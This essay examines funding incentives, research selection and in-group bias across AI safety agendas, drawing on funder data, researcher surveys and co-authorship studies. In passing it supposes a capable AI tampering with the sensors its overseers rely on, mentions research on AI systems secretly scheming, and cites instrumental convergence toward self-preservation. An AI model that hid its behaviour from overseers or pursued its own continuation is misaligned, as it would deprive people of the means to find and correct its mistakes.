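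Berger wants to rely on this approach less. His budget is growing quickly, and he would like to help create organisations that can absorb large sums. Project Tailwind, the funder's call for founders, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field's donors by Manifund, a grant platform that is also a donor. An agenda that needs engineers and computing power can use $200 million, but one that needs a dozen mathematicians can't. Researchers may now gain more from this funder if their agenda is scalable than if it is neglected.

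An AI company gains if alignment looks solvable while development continues at full speed, because otherwise it would have a reason to stop. It also gains if work on its own models counts as alignment research, because it can then use the same spending to improve its product and respond to critics. One LessWrong reviewer disliked most of Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* but agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think the problem is easy.

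Pay strengthens the effect. Berger, explaining why he might raise salaries, wrote that some people his organisation tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year" doing safety work at big AI companies. He named no company or job, so this is a recruiter's impression. A pay gap can bias both those who take the company job and those who turn it down. The first group has a reason to believe that the work there matters, while the second has a reason to believe that it doesn't, because otherwise their sacrifice achieved little.

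Individuals also have an interest in protecting the value of their training. Suppose an interpretability researcher expects five more useful years before superintelligence arrives and would need two of them to become competent in agent foundations. If a year of her present work is worth 1 and a year of competent agent foundations work is worth v, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 3v, so she should move only if v is above 1.67. With three years left, v would have to be above 3.

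A researcher who would have to retrain to switch agendas can reasonably stay even if she thinks the other agenda is 50% more valuable. But it is unpleasant to believe for five years that her work is second best and that she is too far along to change, and it is more comfortable to decide that the other agenda is worthless. The need to retrain justifies staying, but it is not evidence about the other agenda. The same is true for a theorist who would have to learn to run experiments.

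### Two newcomers

Wentworth's main explanation for streetlighting doesn't require anyone to be biased. He imagines two new researchers with the same background and the same sort of short grant. Bob works on debate, while Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an honest report of what an AI system knows.

After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance, which is technical work in support of policy. She might instead have carried on until she burned out or her funders noticed she had produced nothing. Bob has some small results, feels he is making progress and applies for more money. His funders can see the results but can't easily tell whether they improve humanity's chances, so they renew the grant.

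When funders across a field repeatedly keep only the researchers who have results to show, they remove nearly everyone who chose a hard problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20% of the hard group and 80% of the easy group have results and keep their funding. After three years, about 26 people remain on the easy problems and probably nobody on the hard ones.

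The model predicts this crowding whether the easy problems are worthless or exactly what the field needs, as Wentworth acknowledges. So the popularity of work on current models isn't evidence that the work is valuable or that it is worthless. Calling it streetlighting requires arguments about the research itself.

Short grants probably speed up the sorting. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that small grants and training programmes pushed newcomers to AI control into running experiments by their third day. Many copied Redwood Research's work without learning why Redwood had chosen it, and the commenter thought much of that effort was wasted. The commenter would have preferred that they read for six weeks first, and guessed that their mentors would have been happier with this than the newcomers expected. On this account, the newcomers were deferring to people they admired, and such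 deference can fill a field with unhelpful work even when no one is seeking money or prestige.

Wentworth also blames recruitment. He says most newcomers have come through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thinks few of them know enough to see any way into the hard problems. Berger presents the same supply of people as a success. MATS, the training programme, began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant from his organisation, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

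A programme can have a high placement rate even if the field is working on the wrong problems. The rate measures whether the field hires the programme's graduates, so in that case a high rate only means that the programme prepares people well for those problems.

### Flinching from the hard part

Many individuals seem to drift towards easier problems before any funder has judged them, so selection doesn't explain the drift. Wentworth offers a "flinching away" model to explain it, using a third invented researcher, Carol.

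Carol is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a capable AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, so that the cameras show everything is fine when it isn't. Researchers then lose the feedback they need to find mistakes and correct them. She wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, which Wentworth regards as her first thought about the real difficulty. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start, and she goes back to something easier. The reasons come afterwards. She may:

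- add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say that it would be impossible otherwise;
- say that she is only trying to make useful progress on part of it;
- say that her work is for near-term systems, which may then solve the harder problem;
- never think about the question, because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth thinks this is the most common.

His only evidence from outside alignment is a workshop where people tried to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. He had heard that participants very reliably introduced simplifying assumptions and declared the puzzle impossible without them. This makes the first reaction on the list plausible. But the game's levels are known to have solutions, so refusing to simplify is always right there, and nobody knows whether it is right in alignment.

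The model also explains too much. Two of Carol's "rationalizations", that partial progress helps and that the first capable systems can help align later ones, are the main arguments for incremental work. Wentworth says a person who is flinching will always find another reason if someone refutes the last one. If so, no reply Carol makes could count against the diagnosis. One reviewer called this kind of post "armchair psychologizing" about opponents and his least favourite kind on LessWrong.

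In some cases, a researcher's history could show whether she flinched or made a judgement. If she gave the same argument for incremental work before she had met the hard problem, she can't have invented it to escape that problem. Someone who spends six months on the hard problem, writes down what she tried and then leaves has done what Alice did. Wentworth didn't report such histories for real researchers, so his post can't show how many of the people he had in mind are like Carol.

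### Theory without results

Wentworth applied these models to people who work on current systems, but with small changes they also fit his own camp. In the selection model, researchers need visible output to stay in the field. If donors believe a problem is so hard that nobody should expect results for years, a lack of output hurts a researcher much less, and renewal comes to depend on whether respected colleagues think the work is promising. Suppose those colleagues approve of 70% of theorists each year. Of the 50 people who started on hard problems, about 17 remain after three years, whether or not their approach can ever work.

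Wentworth's evidence that physicists and the people at ILIAD have traction is of this kind. The people judging their progress share his view of the problem, and seeing a way to start can be as misleading as Bob's small results.

Theorems are also visible output, and it is easier to prove something about an idealised agent than to find out whether any real system resembles it. Mathematicians can therefore also choose problems because they are easier, even if other problems matter more. A theorist who notices that neural networks violate his assumptions can make all of Carol's excuses. He can keep the assumptions because the problem is hopeless without them, call the theorem partial progress, hope that somebody will connect it to real systems later, or avoid thinking about the mismatch because his friends admire the proof.

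In practice, this research offers little security. MIRI has given up technical work. Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on systems that let people correct them, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, an average of $16,500 each. People would not choose this work for an easy living, though they might choose it because they enjoy the mathematics.

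### Choosing the convenient theory

In Wentworth's third story, an invented chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence. He needs a safety strategy, perhaps for show or perhaps because he is sincerely worried but inclined to rationalise. He consults two clever people, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's view, on a generous reading, sometimes allows racing. Sam makes Paul's view company policy, and the version that spreads among his staff is friendlier to racing than anything Paul said.

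The names allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but Wentworth gives no evidence that such meetings took place. Paul can be completely honest, because he formed his opinion for good reasons and the company then chose it for a different one. His sincerity therefore wouldn't show that his theory won on its merits, though the theory may still be right.

Ngo gives real examples, beginning with how researchers justified their projects. They often argued that a project would advance alignment more than it advanced AI's capabilities. This claim depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe, so people can focus on whichever possible history makes their favourite project look good.

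His main example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is unused potential, such as computing power that developers could use to train AI but haven't yet. If a lot builds up, somebody might use it all at once, and AI would improve suddenly. The argument is that progress now uses up this potential, so later progress is slower and safer. Christiano defended work on RLHF (training on people's ratings) partly on these grounds, and said that investing in language-model agents now would significantly slow progress later.

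Ngo objects that doing work earlier usually gives people more time to build on it. He also thinks that safety researchers found overhang arguments for speeding up almost every input to AI, including algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other input would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". If people keep relieving one bottleneck because they expect another to slow progress, they eventually relieve them all.

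Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The story comes only from Ngo, and Altman may have changed his mind. But when someone's reasons reverse and their recommendation stays the same, an outsider has good grounds to suspect that the recommendation came first. The same is true of any camp that finds a new reason each year why experiments on current models are useless.

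Some of Ngo's other inferences are weaker. He recalls people at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer path than reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that the company favoured, and that speeding up language models was therefore good for safety. Alignment researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could honestly fear DeepMind's approach, which rewarded agents in simulated worlds that imitated human evolution, and still be comfortable with RLHF, which rewards a text model for answers people like.

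Ngo's account also includes people who acted against their employers' interests, at least in private. He understands that Christiano opposed OpenAI's push to scale up its models. But he could find no public criticism from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo thinks this silence let Christiano's reputation count in favour of OpenAI's strategy. Geoffrey Irving, who helped start language-model work at DeepMind, left to work for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that the arguments for doing safety research at AI companies were correct in many cases but "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo also praises Anthropic for holding back its chatbot until after ChatGPT's release.

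The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that he was probably a central example of the people Ngo hoped to persuade to leave. He disagreed strongly with Ngo about how science makes progress and thought it harmful to restrict which questions researchers may ask. But he listed points on which a more detailed analysis could make him substantially rethink his career. Although this is easy to say, people who are only defending a position seldom name what would change their minds.

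### Restraint earns little

Ngo wants people to give up money and influence when keeping them would mean deceiving themselves. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague replied that hardly anyone gets credit for this. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, which companies later did. The group published none of these ideas and went on with its theoretical work. The member thought publishing could have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money.

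Attention works the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo is well known for his integrity because he left OpenAI and then warned the public about the company. The ACS member pointed out that Kokotajlo would have had difficulty getting noticed if he had foreseen the problem and never joined. Ngo accepted that his own prestige and money came from OpenAI and that readers should therefore be more sceptical of him.

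Wentworth answered that he could very likely earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but that the choice was obvious because he would rather not die. The ACS member doubted that most people could keep choosing this way, because their beliefs would change until the well-paid job seemed harmless or even helpful. Intelligent people would just find better justifications. This is close to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, and it implies that a company's safety staff will be sincere.

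Several people looked for ways to reward restraint. One suggested that inventors publish encrypted fingerprints of dangerous ideas and reveal the ideas once others had found them. Another had considered this and decided that proving an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments. A third noted that anyone can claim credit for things they haven't done, and thought it might be easier to assign blame for harm. Ngo expects groups that reward restraint to achieve more in the end, even if they stay small.

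The ACS member's evidence is one group's account of its own difficulties, which may have had other causes, and the group's funding has grown since the start of 2026. But if the account is right, the critics also have a motive. People who held back and got nothing for it can gain a reputation from their restraint only by persuading others that those who went ahead did harm.

### Who pays

The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from Manifund's survey, updated on 1 November 2026. Many are Manifund's best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

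| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
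| Six smaller funders together | 32 | 93 | Four of the six |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, but the share for AI is uncertain because the $1 billion covers all the catastrophic risks it works on, including engineered pandemics. Berger's letter gives a narrower figure for technical AI safety, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These figures exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

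Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures.

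The alternative funders are less separate than they appear in the table. Jaan Tallinn has been the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but in 2026 Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million that its main round recommended. Moskovitz is also a donor to Lightcone Commons. Different people choose each fund's grants, so a researcher whom Coefficient Giving rejects can still get a second opinion. But if one donor withdrew, several funds would now lose money at once.

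The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The people with the most money to give have therefore spent years forming opinions about which agendas deserve it.

Few of these funders accept unsolicited applications at any time. Those that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving's open calls add to this, but it finds most of its grants through its own research, and Macroscopic tells applicants that it doesn't respond to most proposals. Researchers therefore gain a good deal from being noticed by a few dozen grant-makers, and one way to get noticed is to make the striking claim that everyone else is on the wrong track.

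### What funders have at stake

A funder that has built up a field has a stake in believing that the field works. In his letter, Berger lists AI safety among his organisation's proudest achievements and says that its grantees have gone on to do "field-defining work". If Wentworth is right about the field, that record is much worse than it looks. Berger also wrote that by early 2025 technical progress was held back mainly by a shortage of funding and talent, and no longer by a shortage of useful research paradigms. Wentworth thinks almost the opposite. Berger may be right, and his view is also the one under which a funder with a rapidly growing budget can do the most good.

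Grant-makers' time also matters, and Berger calls it scarce. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI safety, by Manifund's estimate, to give away perhaps a billion dollars. Checking whether a team published the experiments it promised takes less time than judging whether a new theory of agency is on the right track, so a busy funder has a reason to prefer Bob. Some gifts also favor one side. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers on AI agents' safety and security computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. Computing power is of little use to someone proving theorems.

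Some funders have a financial interest in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. The foundation had not published a list of that programme's grants by 1 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are also among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. An AI company that funds outside research has a reason to prefer agendas that don't require it to stop developing AI.

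Other funders have tried to remove their financial interest. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that their funding of AI policy stays independent of the companies' profits. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules can't do much about friendships, former jobs or a funder's pride in its earlier choices.

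### The OpenAI grant and other ties

The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Good Ventures acknowledged in its own statement that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

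The seat gave the funder influence over a company that might become very important. It also gave Karnofsky a share of the responsibility for that company, and so a reason to think well of its approach. Open Philanthropy's page about an earlier grant competition named Dario Amodei, who later led OpenAI's safety team, as one of its scientific advisers and a member of the panel that reviewed proposals. When a field has few experts, a funder seeking advice will often get it from people who work, or will later work, for its grantees.

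OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before publication. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, published that October, has a notice that MIRI's staff reviewed it too, so OpenAI's review doesn't appear to have been special treatment.

That second grant gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Before it, Hoffman had argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the OpenAI grant was the price of a board seat. He thought it likely that OpenAI wasn't working on problems relevant to superintelligence, and that presenting its work as a route to safety drew money and attention away from groups that were, such as MIRI. The difference in size between the grants doesn't prove him right, because Open Philanthropy had separate doubts about MIRI's approach and might not have given it more if OpenAI had never existed.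 Funders know that other people read a grant as a ranking, and Open Philanthropy later explained that it had also worried in 2016 that a large grant to MIRI "might signal a stronger endorsement" than it intended.

Newer ties between funders and researchers are more ordinary. Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined MATS, one of his grantees, as a research manager in December 2025. He also wrote that several of his longest-serving AI strategists had left, and that organisations such as Forethought and METR could be excellent homes for similar work, some of which his own organisation could support. At Lightcone Commons, the evaluators advising on about $45 million include Yudkowsky, Soares and Ngo, who have all publicly criticised most of the field's research. Their views are at least well known to applicants. Disclosure lets outsiders discount a judgement, but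 they still have to guess by how much.

### What funders decline to support

When funders explain what they exclude, they mostly cite the type of applicant or the risk of embarrassment, and rarely say that an agenda's research is poor. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, mostly in small grants, closed in August 2026. Its managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Such friction affects people who work alone on unusual theories, although the fund's successor and several other programmes now offer small grants.

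The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds said in 2026 that it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Its chief executive admitted that the round had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the organisation hadn't forwarded some applications that evaluators had recommended. In October the fund withdrew the rest of a grant it had recommended for Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable rather than any fault in his research.

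The organisation now consults a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed proposals, though their opinions aren't binding. It asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and to give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. Organisations that know the field well enough to advise on other people's grants usually have agendas of their own. The organisation has named only four panel members, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which do AI safety work, so applicants can't check the interests of the other five.

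## How much in-group bias is there within AI safety?

Nobody has properly measured in-group bias within AI safety. In-group bias means rating your own group's work above equally good work from outside it, so detecting it requires several camps' opinions of the same work and some way to allow for real differences in quality. The existing evidence is thin, consisting of a few surveys, a co-authorship study, complaints from people who know the field well, and some researchers who turned against their own agendas.

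### What 125 researchers thought of each other's directions

The most useful survey was run in 2024 by AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment agenda. The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a LessWrong post, and promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who had research funding. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that 18% of the sample led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and most were under 30.

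Respondents rated groups of research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". From most to least promising, the order was:

- evaluations and interpretability;
- methods for shaping a model's behaviour or goals, such as eliminating deception;
- using AI systems to solve alignment;
- theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility.

Respondents also accurately predicted how the community as a whole would rate the same research directions. Their predictions on other questions were less accurate. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and they wrongly expected colleagues to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible.

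Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, and they doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Soares and Wentworth would share both doubts. But a field can be behind schedule without its work being worthless, and respondents were more hopeful about significant progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

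The ranking can't show whether the raters favoured their own camps. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents work on evaluations or interpretability and 10 on theory, and that everyone gives their own direction 2 points and everything else 0. Evaluations and interpretability would average 1.2 and theory 0.2 from loyalty alone. Unbiased raters who thought evaluations more useful could produce the same averages. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how the theorists rated interpretability and how the interpretability researchers rated theory, but Berg and colleagues averaged everyone together. They published the anonymised answers, so someone could attempt the comparison for respondents who named their employer.

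One minor result suggests that temperament affects these ratings. People who discounted future rewards more heavily were slightly keener on theory, with a correlation of 0.19. That correlation explains less than 4% of the variance, and the researchers looked at many such pairs, so the result may be due to chance.

### Who answered

A reader commenting on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* doubted that the sample represented the field. They had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked about things that seemed irrelevant, and they guessed that those who finished it were mostly junior and often had no full-time job in alignment. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of respondents had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, and that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken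 part.

The reader admitted to speculating, but some of the figures support a milder version of the objection. The company gave away $3,720 at $40 per qualifying respondent, so 93 people qualified. Of these, 63 sent their money to AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers. They may have thought those programmes needed it most, but recent trainees would also make that choice. The employers that respondents named don't include MIRI, ARC or Google DeepMind, so the sample may be missing some of the theorists whose opinions matter most here.

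AE Studio's companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, recruited in the same way, found them lukewarm about AI risk as a cause, and it drew a similar complaint. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone with much larger samples called this finding overstated, because the most engaged members do prioritize such long-term causes. Recruiting through a forum post reaches only people who read the forum that month and have 15 minutes to spare.

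The ranking itself has some independent support. A MATS staff member reported that the program's applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had similar preferences, with theory last.

AE Studio also had a stake in the results. It says it is interested in "neglected approaches", most of which it expects would fall into the unpopular theory group, and it took the doubts about the field as support for pursuing them. It suggested that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. This explanation is close to Wentworth's charge of streetlighting, but none of the survey's questions tested it.

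### Newer surveys

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered. They rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They rated tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's promise score was the product of its two average ratings.

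Six of the ten most promising areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and theory came near the bottom. That theory was mostly about why machine learning works, such as how training shapes what a network learns, so the low ranking is weak evidence about agent foundations. Eliciting latent knowledge scored 4.25 out of 5 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda that needs ten years of thought will always do badly on a question about two years and $10 million.

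The survey method O'Brien and colleagues used makes in-group bias almost impossible to see. They encouraged people to rate only areas they knew, and first invited researchers who were lead authors on the publications cited as examples of each area. Many respondents must therefore have rated a field that their own paper represented. All but one respondent gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. Loyalty would produce that result, but so would people choosing to work on things they think are worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own area would spread any bias evenly, but that works only if every camp inflates its ratings by the same amount, which they couldn't check because the answers were anonymous. The samples were also tiny, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from three people.

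Field (2025) studied a wider divide in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about ten of them safety researchers. He found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The people least worried about catastrophe knew the least about safety concepts. Across all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with specialised machine-learning concepts.

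Some dismissals across this divide may therefore come from not knowing the other side's work. The same could be true between camps within AI safety, but Field's sample included far too few safety researchers to tell, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) put questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and then to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, to compare the answers. The organisers reported that people they spoke to had very different intuitions about where the community stood. This fits poorly with the accurate predictions in the 2024 survey, although the polls covered disputed issues and the survey covered research directions.

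### Who writes papers with whom

Another approach is to look at whom researchers work with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They labelled 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by the safety and ethics keywords they matched, then labelled authors by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If people chose partners at random from two groups of about equal size, the figure would be about 50%.

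The 83.1% figure probably overstates the gap, because an author's label comes from the same papers that count as collaborations. Two people who have only ever written together will always be on the same side. Half the repeat authors (2,328) had mixed records. Under the paper's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would make at least one of them mixed. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, so the result depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted those authors.

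Their other measures show a smaller gap. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors could connect:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average of the safety-only and ethics-only pairs is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller stress that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole co-authorship network rather than the divide between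 safety and ethics. The number of co-authors each person has doesn't fully explain it, because the figure fell to 38% when Roytburg and Miller kept those numbers fixed but randomised who worked with whom.

Even a wide gap wouldn't prove bias. People write papers with colleagues who share their topic, office and grant. Researchers in different camps may also have different aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses of the word "alignment": making AI do its tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening social problems, and keeping it from taking over. They point out that making a model state fewer falsehoods serves the first two aims but can worry people concerned with the third, because it makes the model more competent. Two researchers could judge each other's work fairly and still have no paper to write together.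 Conversely, people who share an office for years can still think little of each other's research.

Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads or cites whom. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the camps within AI safety, and the same method would probably work badly for them, because Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and blog posts, and a good deal of agent foundations research appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

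### Publishing, training and funding in one circle

The best-known complaint about the field is that it is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who train in programmes funded by a few donors with ties to effective altruism, publish on LessWrong, and live with, date and befriend one another. Posting on the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors, which makes its criticism more credible than that of an outsider promoting a rival programme.

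Some critics think this has already distorted research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to studies of ape language 50 years ago. They warned that a close-knit group of authors who already expect rogue AI may be too quick to see it in ambiguous results.

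Respondents to the 2024 survey made similar complaints. According to AE Studio, which used a language model to summarise the answers, they called the community small, insular and too easily led by a few prominent thinkers, and worried that it had no objective measure of research impact. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot that checked alignment papers for basic safeguards and found none with independent verification. The planned sample of at least 30 papers covers four areas, all experimental, so it will leave out theoretical work.

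The insularity has reasons other than bias. Until recently most academics considered alignment a fringe subject, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Conference review takes at least three months, which seems very long to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, explained that hiring someone he already knew saved him the work of vetting a stranger. This preference for the in-group is sensible when time is short, but it disadvantages good researchers whom nobody in the group has met.

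This criticism is about the divide between AI safety and everyone else. It applies much less to the camps within AI safety, which share websites, training programmes and donors. A theorist and an interpretability researcher who both post on LessWrong probably see more of each other's objections than they would in separate university departments. The arguments under *PSA* and *The Field of AI Alignment*, for example, took place on LessWrong.

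### The ILIAD organiser

One of those arguments began when Wentworth exempted the people at ILIAD, the alignment theory conference, from his negative verdict on the field. One of the organisers replied on LessWrong that they were flattered but uneasy about the conference being pulled into an "alignment culture war". The organiser shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought blanket dismissals were silly, and defended several kinds of work that Wentworth thought little of, including debate, tools for finding the concepts inside a neural network, and alarming demonstrations that might influence policy.

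The organiser still believed that mathematical research was neglected and perhaps crucial, but accepted that it might come too late, or fail entirely, while incremental ideas succeeded. The organiser also quoted Adam Shai, another critic of mainstream methods, who wrote that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show a better way, and that incremental research at least produces things anyone can test. The organiser may have had practical reasons to stay on good terms with the rest of the field, and did argue in the reply that antagonising people makes theory harder to promote, but accepting the praise would still have been easier.

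Not every theorist agreed. One said the next researcher would add more in theory because so few people work there, and saw some value in telling harsh truths. Another had talked with many people in alignment and, judging from those conversations and the research they choose, wrote that most don't understand the main objections to their own work. The organiser answered that they understand the objections very well, but the theorist didn't believe this.

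Someone's choice of research is poor evidence of whether they understand the objections to it, because a person who has understood an objection and rejected it will choose the same project as a person who has never grasped it. The 2024 survey doesn't help either, because it tested whether researchers knew which directions their colleagues favoured, not whether they could explain why a rival thought the researcher's direction hopeless.

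### Turning against one's own agenda

Several AI safety camps have criticised their own work, which would almost never happen if in-group bias were overwhelming. MIRI is the clearest example. It told everyone else that they were missing the hard bits of alignment, then ended its own technical research in 2024. An organisation that was harsh only towards rivals would have continued that research and asked for more money.

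MIRI's change of course doesn't mean that its judgement of rivals was fair, though. It gave up its own programme without becoming more impressed by anyone else's, so it may have been too pessimistic about all of them. Pessimism about all technical research also helps its case for a slowdown. And an organisation may stop research because it doesn't expect to have time to finish, without thinking that the research was on the wrong track.

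Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This gives some support to Hendrycks's criticism, because the people who cut the work back had strong reasons to defend it. But DeepMind had less to lose than MIRI did, since a large company can move researchers to another project and keep paying them.

Garriga-Alonso's resignation in December 2025 and Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction risk the next month both made work like their own look less urgent. Ngo, who had worked at two AI companies, moved towards agent foundations instead. If the well-placed insiders who changed their minds had all come to the same conclusion, that would be strong evidence for it, but these three did not.

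Public reversals are also a biased sample, because a researcher who resigns over a change of opinion makes news and one who examines a rival's case without changing sides does not. Someone who has left has a new position to justify and may judge the old agenda too harshly. People can also describe a move made for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a quarrel, as a change of mind.

When people leave a camp, its average rating of its own agenda can change too. Suppose 50 people share an agenda, 40 of them rate it 8 out of 10, and the other 10 have come to rate it 3. The average is 7. If those 10 leave, the average rises to 8, though nobody who remains has changed their opinion. Readers who compare surveys from before and after might mistake the rise for growing bias.

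### Blind ratings that nobody has collected

The missing measurement is a set of blind ratings, in which several camps judge the same pieces of work without knowing who wrote them. With invented scores out of ten, the unblinded version might look like this:

| | Theory papers | Experimental papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists' average rating | 7 | 4 |
| Experimenters' average rating | 5 | 7 |

Theorists rate theory 2 points higher than experimenters do, and experimenters rate experiments 3 points higher than theorists do, so the camps favour their own work by an average of 2.5 points. This figure doesn't depend on which papers are better, because both camps read the same ones, or on whether one camp is stricter in general. If theorists took a point off every rating, the gaps would become 1 and 4, which still average 2.5.

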